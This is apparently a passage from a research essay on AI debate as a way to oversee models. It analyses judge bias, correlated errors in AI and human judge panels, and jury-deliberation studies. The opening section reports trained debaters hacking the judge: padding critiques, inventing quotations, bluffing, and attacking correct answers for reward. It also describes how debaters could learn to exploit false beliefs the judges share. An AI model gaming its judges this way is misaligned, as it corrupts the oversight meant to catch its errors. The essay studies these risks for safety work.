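In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. They got their good results after limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions stopped doing so because it earned more reward by attacking them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach debaters to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

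The solver in the Wells experiment improved even though its judge was getting worse. This is possible when an unfair critic lowers the reward for all solutions but correct ones still earn more than incorrect ones. A false belief that favours the wrong answer is more dangerous, because it can make incorrect solutions earn more on the questions it concerns. The solver would then learn the wrong answers to those questions, and more thoroughly with more training.

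Training debaters to win can make judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found this in debates about stories the judges had not read. But those judges had few beliefs about the stories for a debater to exploit.

### Whether an opponent can expose the trick

Defenders of debate could reply that the opponent can point out these tricks. If a debater pads a speech with jargon, the opponent can say so and translate it, and if a debater relies on the common belief about mirrors, the opponent can explain where that belief comes from.

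The detective debates did not test this reply. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so no debater responded to the jargon or the fallacies, and their figure of 8.6 points is the effect of an unanswered trick.

Other experiments suggest that judges are harder to manipulate when debaters can answer each other. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before replying and had fewer than 50 words for its verdict. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed in capital letters. When the solver could respond, the judge resisted these tactics better, and the solver was nearly as accurate as in debates with the normal judge. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) likewise found that extra rounds made debates more resistant to judge hacking. The paper imitated training by generating many speeches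 and keeping those the judge liked best. However, improving both debaters this way worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving only the solver against a fixed critic. If that also holds in full training, the presence of a critic matters more than whether the critic learns.

The opposing debater must notice an error before it can expose it. *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026) found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its criticism as a claim to check rather than as expert testimony. A reader discussing the paper warned that a critic from the same model family as the judge may miss the same errors. Debaters could likewise miss errors that rest on people's misconceptions if they learned those misconceptions from human writing.

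Even a well-informed opponent can fail, because the judge must also accept the correction. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. Another, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was too stubborn or too erratic. An earlier study by an overlapping group, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined 12 mistakes by its strongest AI judge on a logic task. Eleven came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument.

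The detective debates give a rough idea of how many judges an exposure would have to reach. After giving their verdicts, 30% of the judges of rewritten debates correctly identified which side was biased. They had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. If recognising the bias caused that difference, about 87% of judges would have to recognise it before the biased side's overall win rate fell to 50%. The true figure could be higher, because people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

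A bias that all the judges share can also stop the opponent from learning to expose it. Suppose one judge in four can be persuaded that a long speech is mostly padding. Pointing out the padding then wins a few extra debates, so training makes the debater do it more often and better. If no judge can be persuaded, pointing it out wins nothing and uses up words, so training does not encourage it. Similarly, if all the judges were certain that stepping back works and took any proof to the contrary for a trick, honest debaters would learn to leave out the halfway argument about the mirror.

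Developers can curb a bias once they have found it, as Kenton and colleagues did with word limits, though the limits also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They found the problem because they had an answer key. Researchers who shared a false belief with their judges would not detect it this way. As the debaters learned to defend the belief, the judges would agree with them more often, and the training would appear to be working.

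## When several judges vote

Developers who don't trust a single judge can ask several and go with the majority. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that juries could make judge hacking harder. A majority vote corrects mistakes that judges make independently, but it tends to confirm a mistake that most of them share.

### Condorcet's theorem and its two conditions

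In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes competence and independence. Competence means that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%. Independence means that whether one member is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. At d′ = 1, a neutral judge of AI debates is right 69% of the time. A majority vote of seven such judges would be right 86% of the time if their errors were independent, and a vote of fifteen would be right 94% of the time.

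If each member of a group is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

Votes can be dependent even when the voters have no contact, because the votes can have common causes. People often overlook this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a tempting mistake. Jurors who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness, learned the same methods, or sat in the same hot room. Suppose a hundred people in a hundred cities each judge the mirror debate alone, and all of them have spent years stepping back from mirrors to see more. If we learned that the first fifty got it wrong, we should expect most of the others to be wrong too.

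### How many judges a panel is worth

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. To calculate it, researchers score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, correlate the scores of every pair of judges across all the questions, and average the results. A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means the judges always err together.

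The effective number of judges on a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers and so add less information than people from different neighbourhoods would. It gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be as noisy as the panel's. For example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average ρ of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. If ρ stays the same as the panel grows, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

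### Seven judges with the same prior

Suppose every judge on a panel has the same 70:30 prior, that prior is right on 70% of the questions, and d′ = 1. Suppose also that, for any given question, the judges' impressions of the debate vary independently. The table shows how often the majority would be right.

| Judges | Neutral panel | Biased panel, prior right | Biased panel, prior wrong | Biased panel, all questions |
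|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 91% | 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 77% | 98% | 30% | 77% |
| 7 | 86% | over 99% | 22% | 77% |
| 15 | 94% | over 99% | 14% | 74% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A single biased judge is more accurate than a single neutral one, but a panel of seven biased judges is right 77% of the time, compared with 86% for seven neutral judges. The biased panel is most accurate with three judges. Beyond that, adding judges barely improves accuracy on questions where the prior is right and keeps reducing it on the rest. A very large panel simply follows the prior, so it is right on exactly the 70% of questions where the prior is right.

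These judges can't satisfy both of Condorcet's conditions, competence and independence, at once. They are competent over the full set of questions, but their errors are correlated because they share a prior. If we count only the questions where that prior is wrong, their errors are independent, but the judges are no longer competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a general tension between the two conditions.

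Later theorems allow for dependent votes. Ladha (1992) described the dependence through correlations between pairs of voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) let voters be competent in some circumstances and not in others. In their theorem, a very large group's accuracy equals the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side, which gives 70% here. Under the same theorem, accuracy rises with group size only if good circumstances are at least as common as equally bad ones. Judges who are right 36% of the time on some questions would have to be right 64% of the time on at least as many others. The judges in the table don't meet this condition, which is why adding more of them can lower accuracy.

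The effective number of judges doesn't reveal this danger. In the biased panel ρ is 0.33, so seven judges count as 2.3 independent ones, and an unlimited panel counts as three. Three independent judges who were each right 75% of the time would reach 84% by majority vote, but the unlimited panel reaches only 70%. The formula measures how much the votes repeat one another, regardless of whether the repeated votes are right or wrong.

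Assuming that judges form independent impressions overstates a panel's accuracy when they all read the same transcript, because a debate that the honest side argued badly will mislead most of them. If half of the variance in their impressions comes from the transcript, a neutral panel of unlimited size is right 76% of the time instead of 100%. A biased panel of unlimited size is right 77% of the time overall, but only 31% of the time where the prior is wrong. The neutral panel therefore has no advantage on average, though it still does far better on questions where the prior is wrong. Developers could remove the effect of a bad transcript by giving each judge a different debate on the same question, but the judges would still share the prior.

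### Votes assembled from human verdicts

Carro and colleagues tested voting using the human verdicts from their technology debates. They took 216 people who had each given a verdict alone and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They counted the votes once with equal weight and once with more weight for judges who reported more confidence.

| General belief of most judges in the group | Majority vote, before and after debate | Confidence-weighted vote, before and after debate |
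|---|---|---|
| True (36 groups) | 67% → 83% | 72% → 86% |
| False (36 groups) | 19% → 42% | 19% → 44% |
| All 72 groups | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Both overall gains have a p-value of .028 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the weighted vote's 65.3% is the highest accuracy of any human protocol in the study. Most of the gain comes from the debates. Of the 216 judges, 19.9% went from wrong to right and 6.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points without any voting. When accuracy is near 50%, each one-point rise in individual accuracy raises the accuracy of a vote among three independent judges by about 1.5 points. At that rate, the 13-point individual gain would become 19 points, which is what the groups gained.

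Voting helped only the groups in which most judges began with the true general belief. Across the three experiments that supplied the verdicts, individual judges with the true belief were right 70% of the time after debate, and groups with a majority of them were right 83% of the time. For judges with the false belief, the figures were 44% individually and 42% in groups where they were the majority. The jury theorem predicts this pattern, since voting raises accuracy that is already above 50% and lowers accuracy that is below it. That 42% comes from only 36 groups, though, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 58%.

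The overall figure of 62.5% therefore depends on having similar numbers of judges with each general belief. If all the judges had held the false belief, every group would have been in the second row of the table.

### Juries of AI models

Researchers have measured ρ much more often for AI judges than for people, because a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The highest values come from asking one model the same question repeatedly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, sampled several verdicts from the same model and took the majority. On a set of deliberately tricky examples, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

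Yang and colleagues could predict how accurate a jury would be once they allowed for ρ. Their correction gives each question its own chance of a right answer. When ρ is low, the chances are similar across questions, and when it is high, most are near 0% or 100%. On the tricky examples, the correction cut the typical error of their predictions from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8. Mixing model families did not restore independence, since mixed juries also did worse than independent voters would have.

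Four other papers from 2026 found lower correlations on panels of different judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open models. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, combined 21 configurations of models and prompts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kind of language questions as Kohli. Some values in the table are calculated from the published ones with the formula above.

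| Panel | Judges or votes | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, one Qwen3 model | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, one MiniMax model | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Kohli, language questions | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

A high ρ could simply mean that some questions are harder than others, so Kohli checked for this. The judges were nine models that had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them, then simulated judges that were as accurate as the real ones at each level of difficulty but voted independently. On the main dataset, the simulated panels were right about 94% of the time and the real panel 72%. Differences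 in difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on one question in twenty.

Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. If the models had voted independently, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In AI debate, judges may likewise reach a unanimous verdict more because of what they have in common than because of the arguments.

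A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members. Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best member on any dataset, but identifying the best member requires an answer key, and debate is meant for questions without one.

Choosing judges who make different mistakes may help more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models from roughly the bottom half of the accuracy ranking. In all eight cases, at least one swap made the panel more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the swaps and measured the gains on the same questions, so some of this improvement may be luck.

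The calculated gain is much larger when the shared error is a prior belief. If three of the seven judges with the 70:30 prior leaned equally far the other way, the panel would be right 74% of the time, instead of 22%, on the questions where the other four start out wrong. But this requires finding people who lean the other way, and there may be very few of them for a belief like the one about mirrors.

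Carro and colleagues built panels of AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed some judges to hold a true general belief and the rest to hold a false one, with one side always outnumbering the other by a single judge. With two judges against one, the vote after debate was right 95% of the time when the true belief had the majority and 12% when the false one did. With four against three, the figures were 92% and 21%. Overall accuracy was 54% with three judges and 56% with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two sides were almost equal at both panel sizes, so the experiment did not test what happens when nearly every judge on a growing panel is wrong.

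### Whether people's errors are less correlated

Nobody appears to have published ρ for human judges of AI debates. The closest estimate comes from the people who labelled Kohli's questions. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli drew ten of those labels at random to imitate a panel. Ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, which implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. For the AI models, ρ was 0.33 to 0.39 on the same datasets.

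This seems to favour human juries, but the estimate could not have detected a false belief that most people share. Kohli took the majority label of the 100 people as the correct answer. If 80 of them had made the same mistake, Kohli would have counted their answer as correct and the other 20 people's right answer as wrong. The draws also came from the pooled labels for each question, so they can't show whether particular people make the same mistakes across questions.

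Li and colleagues also compared AI judges with people, but they measured how closely the judges matched the full spread of human opinion. Their 32 models matched it as closely as between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. This measure is useful for anyone who wants a panel to represent what people think, but if most people are wrong about mirrors, a panel that represents them perfectly will be wrong too.

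Estimating ρ properly for debate would require questions whose answers were established independently of popular opinion, with many people judging each question. The judges would also have to record their priors. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether a high ρ came from a shared belief, a misleading transcript or a hard question.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Counting confident votes more heavily should help if judges who are right also tend to be more confident. In the human experiments of Carro and colleagues, confident judges were right more often after debate. About 61% of the verdicts they analysed were right overall, compared with 74% among judges who reported a confidence of at least 75. But weighting votes by confidence changed the result very little in their voting test. After debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 groups and the equal vote in 45, the same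 two-group lead as before the debate.

The AI judges' confidence followed the belief they had been given more than it followed the truth. They were about 10 points more confident when their answer matched the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Judges with a false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Even so, weighting votes by confidence helped the seven-judge panels in which four judges held the false belief, because the other three could sometimes outweigh them. After debate, these panels were right 43% of the time with weighted votes and 21% with equal ones. Weighting can help in this way only if at least one judge already holds the true belief. When the majority held the true belief, weighting let the mistaken minority win more often, and accuracy fell from 92% to 81%.

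Weighting votes by confidence can make a panel worse when every judge has the same prior. Suppose each of the seven judges reports an honest probability, and the panel adds up their log-odds. If the judges are neutral, this raises accuracy from 86% with equal votes to 91%, because a judge who found the debate very convincing counts for more than one who barely leaned. If they all have the 70:30 prior, each report includes that prior as well as the evidence from the debate, so the total counts the prior seven times. On questions where the prior is wrong, accuracy falls from 22% with equal votes to 18%.

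Researchers who record each judge's probability before the debate can correct for this. They can subtract each judge's starting log-odds from the final log-odds, which leaves only what the debate contributed, and then add up the changes across judges. If they think the prior contains some real information, they can add it back once.

| How the panel combines seven judges with a 70:30 prior | Prior right | Prior wrong | All questions |
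|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | over 99% | 22% | 77% |
| Sum of final log-odds | over 99% | 18% | 75% |
| Sum of changes in log-odds | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Sum of changes, plus the prior once | 95% | 84% | 92% |

The correction works this well because the judges in the calculation read the arguments fairly, report their probabilities accurately and form independent impressions. Real judges may do none of these. If confirmation bias makes each judge discount the honest side's arguments, the changes in their log-odds are distorted, and adding up seven changes also adds up the distortion. Carro and colleagues could still try this method on their existing data. Their judges began with different beliefs, so a stronger test would use a question on which nearly everyone starts out wrong.

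## When judges discuss the verdict

Judges who vote separately cannot persuade one another. If developers let them talk before voting, the setting resembles Galam's, and two parts of his rule can be tested: that majorities convert minorities, and that a shared belief breaks ties. Psychologists have studied both divided and tied groups for decades, mostly with mock juries.

### Evenly split juries

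In *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, MacCoun (1984) gave 321 students a simulated trial for car theft. He deliberately made the case close, and 52.6% of the students would have convicted before any discussion. Most of them then deliberated in juries of four and tried to reach a unanimous verdict, and a jury that failed was hung. The table compares these 59 juries with Galam's rule.

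| First votes (convict–acquit) | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung | Galam's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Acquit |
| 1–3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 | Acquit |
| 2–2 | 14 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Acquit with probability k |
| 3–1 | 26 | 10 | 4 | 12 | Convict |
| 4–0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Convict |

Ten of the evenly split juries reached a verdict, and seven of those acquitted, which gives an estimate for k of 0.70 in favour of acquittal. This is the closest to a direct measurement of k, but it is very rough because it rests on only ten verdicts. The true value could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93, and if acquittal and conviction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

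The majority won much less often than Galam's rule predicts. Of the 38 juries that began three to one, 18 reached the majority's verdict, 6 reached the minority's and 14 hung. A lone juror had to win over three others, so the minority's 6 victories involved as many people changing sides (18) as the majority's 18 did.

Lone jurors won about equally often on either side, in 4 of 26 juries when they favoured acquittal and 2 of 12 when they favoured conviction. The tilt towards acquittal appears mainly in the hung juries. Counting both wins and deadlocks, a lone vote for acquittal prevented a conviction in 16 of 26 juries, while a lone vote for conviction prevented an acquittal in 4 of 12. MacCoun reports that majorities for acquittal and majorities for conviction had significantly different success rates, but his statistic matches a test of whether the majority's side predicts the verdict. Among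 juries that reached a verdict, the majority won 8 out of 10 times when it favoured acquittal and 10 out of 14 times when it favoured conviction, a difference that could easily be chance.

A lone juror has this blocking power because criminal juries usually need unanimity. A panel of debate judges could instead vote after talking, and a dissenter could then only try to persuade the others. MacCoun also tested 17 pairs, the group size central to Galam's model, but he combined their verdicts with those of groups of three.

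### A legal rule that breaks ties

MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that factions favouring acquittal reliably prevailed more often than equally large factions favouring conviction. In a new experiment with groups that began split two against two, this tilt towards acquittal was about as large among community members as among students.

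Their next experiment varied the standard of proof. Some participants could convict only if they were sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. Others had to choose whichever side was more likely to be right, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Evenly split groups leaned towards acquittal under reasonable doubt and towards neither side under preponderance. MacCoun's dissertation had shown a similar pattern in far fewer juries. Evenly split juries there acquitted five times and convicted once under reasonable doubt, and acquitted twice and convicted twice under preponderance.

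The legal rule may therefore produce the tilt even if jurors have no private belief that defendants are innocent. In the formula for a single judge, the rule and such a belief have identical effects. A neutral juror who convicts only when at least 90% sure gives the same verdicts as one who starts out 90% sure of innocence and then picks the likelier answer. Researchers who see only verdicts can't tell these jurors apart, though they could if they recorded each juror's probability of guilt.

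The reasonable doubt standard may also work by making one side easier to argue, since someone arguing for acquittal needs only a plausible doubt. MacCoun and Kerr asked some participants to write arguments for both verdicts privately instead of discussing the case. They did not become more lenient, but the participants who discussed it did. MacCoun also found that the reasonable doubt instruction raised the certainty his student jurors required only from 52% to 56%, based on the most accurate estimate available for each student.

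Judges of AI debates normally have to pick the answer they find more likely, so their task resembles the symmetrical condition. The tilt in criminal juries is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a shared false belief would influence them, but it suggests that developers could create a bias by accident. For example, if judges of a debate between a solver and a critic were told to approve only solutions they are sure about, discussion would probably favor the critic, even if the judges had no prior opinion about the problem.

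### Real juries

Field studies have not always found the tilt toward acquittal. In laboratory research, juries that begin with at least two-thirds of their members on one side usually return that side's verdict, and juries without such a majority generally acquit or hang. In *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) looked for the same pattern in 79 criminal trials in Indiana and found no evidence of leniency. A few other field studies found either no asymmetry or one that favoured conviction.

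Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that these researchers' coding would hide part of any leniency. After correcting for this in three of the studies, they found an asymmetry in favour of acquittal, though weaker than in mock juries. They argued that the difference remains because the evidence usually favours one side more clearly in a real trial than in an experiment, where researchers choose a close case.

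The rate of hung juries supports this explanation. Waters and Hans report in *A Jury of One* that about 6% of criminal juries hang. Among MacCoun's four-person juries, 31% did, although his students also had less time. The explanation also fits Galam's idea that a shared leaning matters most when arguments balance. Still, the reanalysis came from the two researchers whose earlier finding was in dispute, and it depends on their view of how to code the first votes.

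### Whether talking weakens a bias

Discussion could reduce bias by reminding people of the evidence. In an experiment by Kaplan and Miller (1978), which MacCoun describes in his dissertation, an obnoxious lawyer, judge or experimenter influenced jurors' first judgements but had no significant effect after they deliberated. Kaplan and Miller reasoned that each juror averages a bias with the facts they have in mind, so the bias counts for less when other jurors mention more facts.

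MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, found the opposite with a different bias. Jurors saw a photograph of either an attractive or an unattractive defendant, and the photograph made no difference to their judgements before discussion. After discussion, they became more lenient, but only towards the attractive defendant. In MacCoun's dissertation, which appears to report the same experiment, juries of all sizes acquitted the attractive defendant 60% of the time and the unattractive one 34% of the time. A difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

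MacCoun suggests that the unattractive defendant did not get the benefit of the doubt that juries usually give in close cases. Attractiveness would then work much like Galam's collective belief, which acts only when people disagree. All four of the evenly split juries with an attractive defendant acquitted him. Of the ten with an unattractive defendant, three acquitted, three convicted and four hung. These numbers are too small to confirm the idea, but researchers could test it the same way. If MacCoun is right, asking judges for their verdicts before they talk would not reveal every bias that affects the final decision.

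Kaplan and Miller's mechanism also depends on jurors having different facts to contribute. Judges of an AI debate have all read the same transcript. One judge might point out an argument that the others missed, but they have less to learn from one another than from the debate itself.

When everyone in a group leans the same way, discussion can strengthen that leaning. In another study MacCoun describes, Bray and Noble (1978) formed six-person juries whose members all scored high or all scored low on authoritarianism. Before deliberation, the low scorers recommended an average sentence of 38 years for murder and the high scorers 56. Afterwards, the averages were 29 and 68. Galam's model doesn't capture this change because opinions in it don't vary in strength. Judges who all believed that stepping back from a mirror helps could likewise become more certain of it after a discussion, and so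 be harder to correct in the next debate.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed the research and concluded that neither individuals nor groups are more biased in general. Which is more biased depends on the group's size, people's initial leanings and, most of all, how the group reaches its decision. If groups of three decide by majority, a bias that raises individual support for an answer from 50% to 60% raises the share of groups choosing it from 50% to 65%. When the same ten-point bias raises individual support from 85% to 95%, the share of groups rises only from 94% to 99%. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, makes a similar point about trial errors, which can matter a great deal in a close case and very little in a lopsided one.

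### People discussing AI debates

To test the effect of discussion, Carro and colleagues had 127 people read an AI debate, answer alone, and then join online chat rooms with two to four judges each. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed each room after three to ten minutes. The judges then answered again, without having to agree.

The debate had raised the judges' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. Only 13 people changed their answer during the discussion, six from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. Among judges who had started with the false general belief, 48% were right both before and after the discussion.

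Carro and colleagues found that about 10% of people switched, not the wholesale conversion that Galam assumes. If opinions had been distributed at random across rooms and each room had followed his rule, between 23% and 29% would have switched, depending on room size. The rooms may have contained less disagreement than a random distribution would produce, because a persuasive or misleading debate would have moved all its readers the same way. The results also combine majority and minority members, so they don't show how often the majority won.

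In another experiment, 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, so each person in effect heard a second, shorter debate. Nine people moved to the right answer and six moved away from it, raising accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Other research on groups has been more encouraging. According to Carro and colleagues, Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that one minute of discussion in small groups made collective answers more accurate than separate individual ones. They also cite Becker, Porter and Centola's *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), in which social influence made politically biased people more accurate and less polarised. The second result is more relevant to a shared prior because it suggests people can correct a bias by learning what others think.

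But much of the research on collective judgement uses numerical estimates, and people can learn more from each other's estimates than from each other's verdicts. Suppose three people estimate that the woman will see 5, 15 and 40 cm more of herself in the mirror if she steps back. They share the misconception, but seeing the other answers could make the person who said 40 more cautious, and the group's average error could shrink. If they can only answer "yes" or "no", all three say "yes", and comparing answers gives them no reason to reconsider.

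### Majorities among AI judges

To study majorities more closely, Carro and colleagues had panels of three Claude judges discuss the debates. They again instructed two judges to hold one belief and the third to hold the other. After reading the debate, the judges set out their main points, replied to each other and gave a final verdict.

Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. The majority had a clear advantage, but it was small in the free discussions. With two majority members for every dissenter, those panels averaged about 0.25 switches towards the majority and 0.16 away from it. This is a net gain for the majority of roughly one person for every 11 or 12 panels, whereas under Galam's rule it would gain one in every panel.

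Debate and discussion had opposite effects on these judges. In the panels without a consensus requirement, judges with a true belief were 97.1% accurate after debate, and those with a false belief were 3.9% accurate. After discussion, these figures were 84.7% and 15.3%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.0%, because equal numbers of panels had true and false majorities. If most panels had started with a false majority, discussion would have lowered overall accuracy by pulling judges towards the majority.

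A judge who alone was right gave way more often (25.8%) than a judge who alone was wrong (17.7%). The gap is not statistically significant, but seven-member panels of Claude judges showed a similar one, at 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect views may have been more persuasive, or that the judges with a false belief may have committed to it more firmly. The first explanation would be a problem for debate in general, while the second might apply only to AI models following an instruction.

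### How a false answer can win without ties

With three judges, k has no role in Galam's model, and his basic rule treats a lone correct judge the same as a lone mistaken one. If one of them yields to the majority more easily, the model needs another assumption to account for that.

*Deviations from the Majority* (Toth and Galam, 2021) presents a local flip model, in which a group sometimes goes against its own majority, with a probability that depends on the size of that majority. A group of three has one probability of flipping when it is split two to one and another when it is unanimous. The equations describe both hierarchies in which a representative may defy the people who elected them and populations in which some people resist the prevailing view. With groups of five, support can have three attractors instead of the usual two.

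However, Toth and Galam use the same probabilities for both opinions, so swapping A and B throughout would simply swap the result. To favour the false answer, two-to-one majorities need different chances of being overturned depending on which side they support. Let f be the chance that a true majority of two ends up with the false answer, and g the chance that a false majority of two ends up with the true one. If unanimous groups never change, then the share p of people who hold the true answer becomes

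p′ = p³ + 3(1 − f)p²(1 − p) + 3gp(1 − p)².

When f and g are both below 1/3, the tipping point is (1 − 3g)/(2 − 3f − 3g). It is 50% if f and g are equal, and higher if true majorities are easier to overturn.

The consensus panels give a rough estimate of this effect. After the debate, 189 of the 386 panels had a majority for the right answer, and 24 of these lost it during discussion, so f is about 0.13. Of the 197 panels with a majority for the wrong answer, 5 ended up right, so g is about 0.03. These values put the tipping point at 60%. An answer that began with 55% support would then lose if it was true and win if it was false.

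Much of that asymmetry may come from how Carro and colleagues scored the panels. They counted the roughly 16 panels that failed to agree as wrong. If all 16 started with a majority for the right answer, discussion overturned only eight correct majorities, and the tipping point falls to 51%. The estimate also treats the few unanimous panels as if they had split two to one. So discussion among copies of one model may put the right answer at a substantial disadvantage or almost none.

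### Mixed panels

Discussion improved accuracy when the judges differed more. Carro and colleagues built mixed panels by choosing each judge at random from five models and giving it an invented identity, with details such as a religion and a political affiliation. During discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in the seven-member mixed panels but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in the seven-member all-Claude panels.

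In the mixed panels, mistaken minority judges switched answers more often than correct ones. With seven judges, 27.8% of mistaken minority judges adopted the right answer, while 11.1% of correct minority judges abandoned it. This reversal of the pattern in the all-Claude panels is very unlikely to be due to chance. With three judges, the figures were 25.8% and 18.7%, and the difference from the all-Claude panels could be due to chance.

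The experiment doesn't show that different backgrounds or viewpoints caused the improvement. The models and the identities changed together, so either could be responsible. The false beliefs also took hold less well in the mixed panels. Even when four of the seven judges had been given a false belief, 57% of individual answers were right before the debate. The right answer therefore probably had a majority in many panels that were supposed to lean the other way, and conformity would have raised accuracy in those panels. This explains the minorities' behaviour less well, although some of the added models may have been harder to argue out of a correct answer.

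The mixed panels also always included judges with each belief, but people of different ages, politics and religions might all be wrong about mirrors. Giving the same false belief to every judge on a panel that varied in these ways would show whether the variety helps.

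## How stubborn real judges are, and whether it is enough

Stubborn judges on the true side could in principle cancel a false belief that the other judges share. In Galam's pair model, they must make up 29% of the population to do this when the false belief wins 70% of ties. No experiment on AI debate appears to have counted stubborn judges, but two have recorded how often people kept their first answer after a debate. Those figures give only a rough upper limit on stubbornness, because people also keep answers for other reasons.

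### Reasons for keeping an answer

Suppose a judge is 95% sure that stepping back from a mirror will show more of her body, and is 70% sure after the debate. Her vote stays the same, but she is much less confident in it. A second judge drops only from 60% to 55% because he gives every argument too little weight, but enough debates would change his mind. A third would have changed her vote if the honest debater had explained the halfway argument more clearly. None of the three is stubborn in Galam's sense, since some argument would eventually change each judge's mind.

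Researchers can easily use a real mirror to find out who is stubborn. The judge notes the lowest part of her body that she can see, steps back and looks again. If she still says that stepping back lets her see more of her body, no debater is likely to persuade her. AI debate is meant for questions without such a demonstration, so researchers would have to give the same person many debates of varying quality. A confident judge should change her mind in the best ones, and a slow one should lose confidence in her answer from one debate to the next. A stubborn judge should keep the same answer however good the arguments are.

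### What happened to right and wrong first answers

The 448 debates about COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had the following outcomes. Some percentages are differences between published rates.

| Answer before and after debate | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Right, then wrong | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong, then right | 15.5% | 17.6% |
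| Wrong, then wrong | 20.3% | 20.4% |

Across both groups, judges kept 85% of their right answers and 55% of their wrong ones. If stubbornness were the main reason for keeping an answer, and equally common among judges with right and wrong answers, the two rates would be similar. The 30-point gap suggests that many judges who kept a right answer did so because they knew something about the claim or found the honest debater more convincing.

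Judges were less likely to correct a wrong answer when they were more confident in it. After debate, they corrected 61.5% of wrong answers given with a confidence of 40 or less, 50.0% of those between 40 and 70, and 33.3% of those above 70. They abandoned 11.8%, 20.2% and 13.1% of right answers in the same confidence ranges, which shows no consistent trend. Since judges still corrected a third of the wrong answers they were most confident in, counting every highly confident judge as stubborn would overestimate how many are.

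Slow updating doesn't explain why some judges stayed wrong, at least among mainstream judges, because on average they became about 10 points more confident in their wrong answers over the debate. They may have been stubborn, or they may have found the false side's case better.

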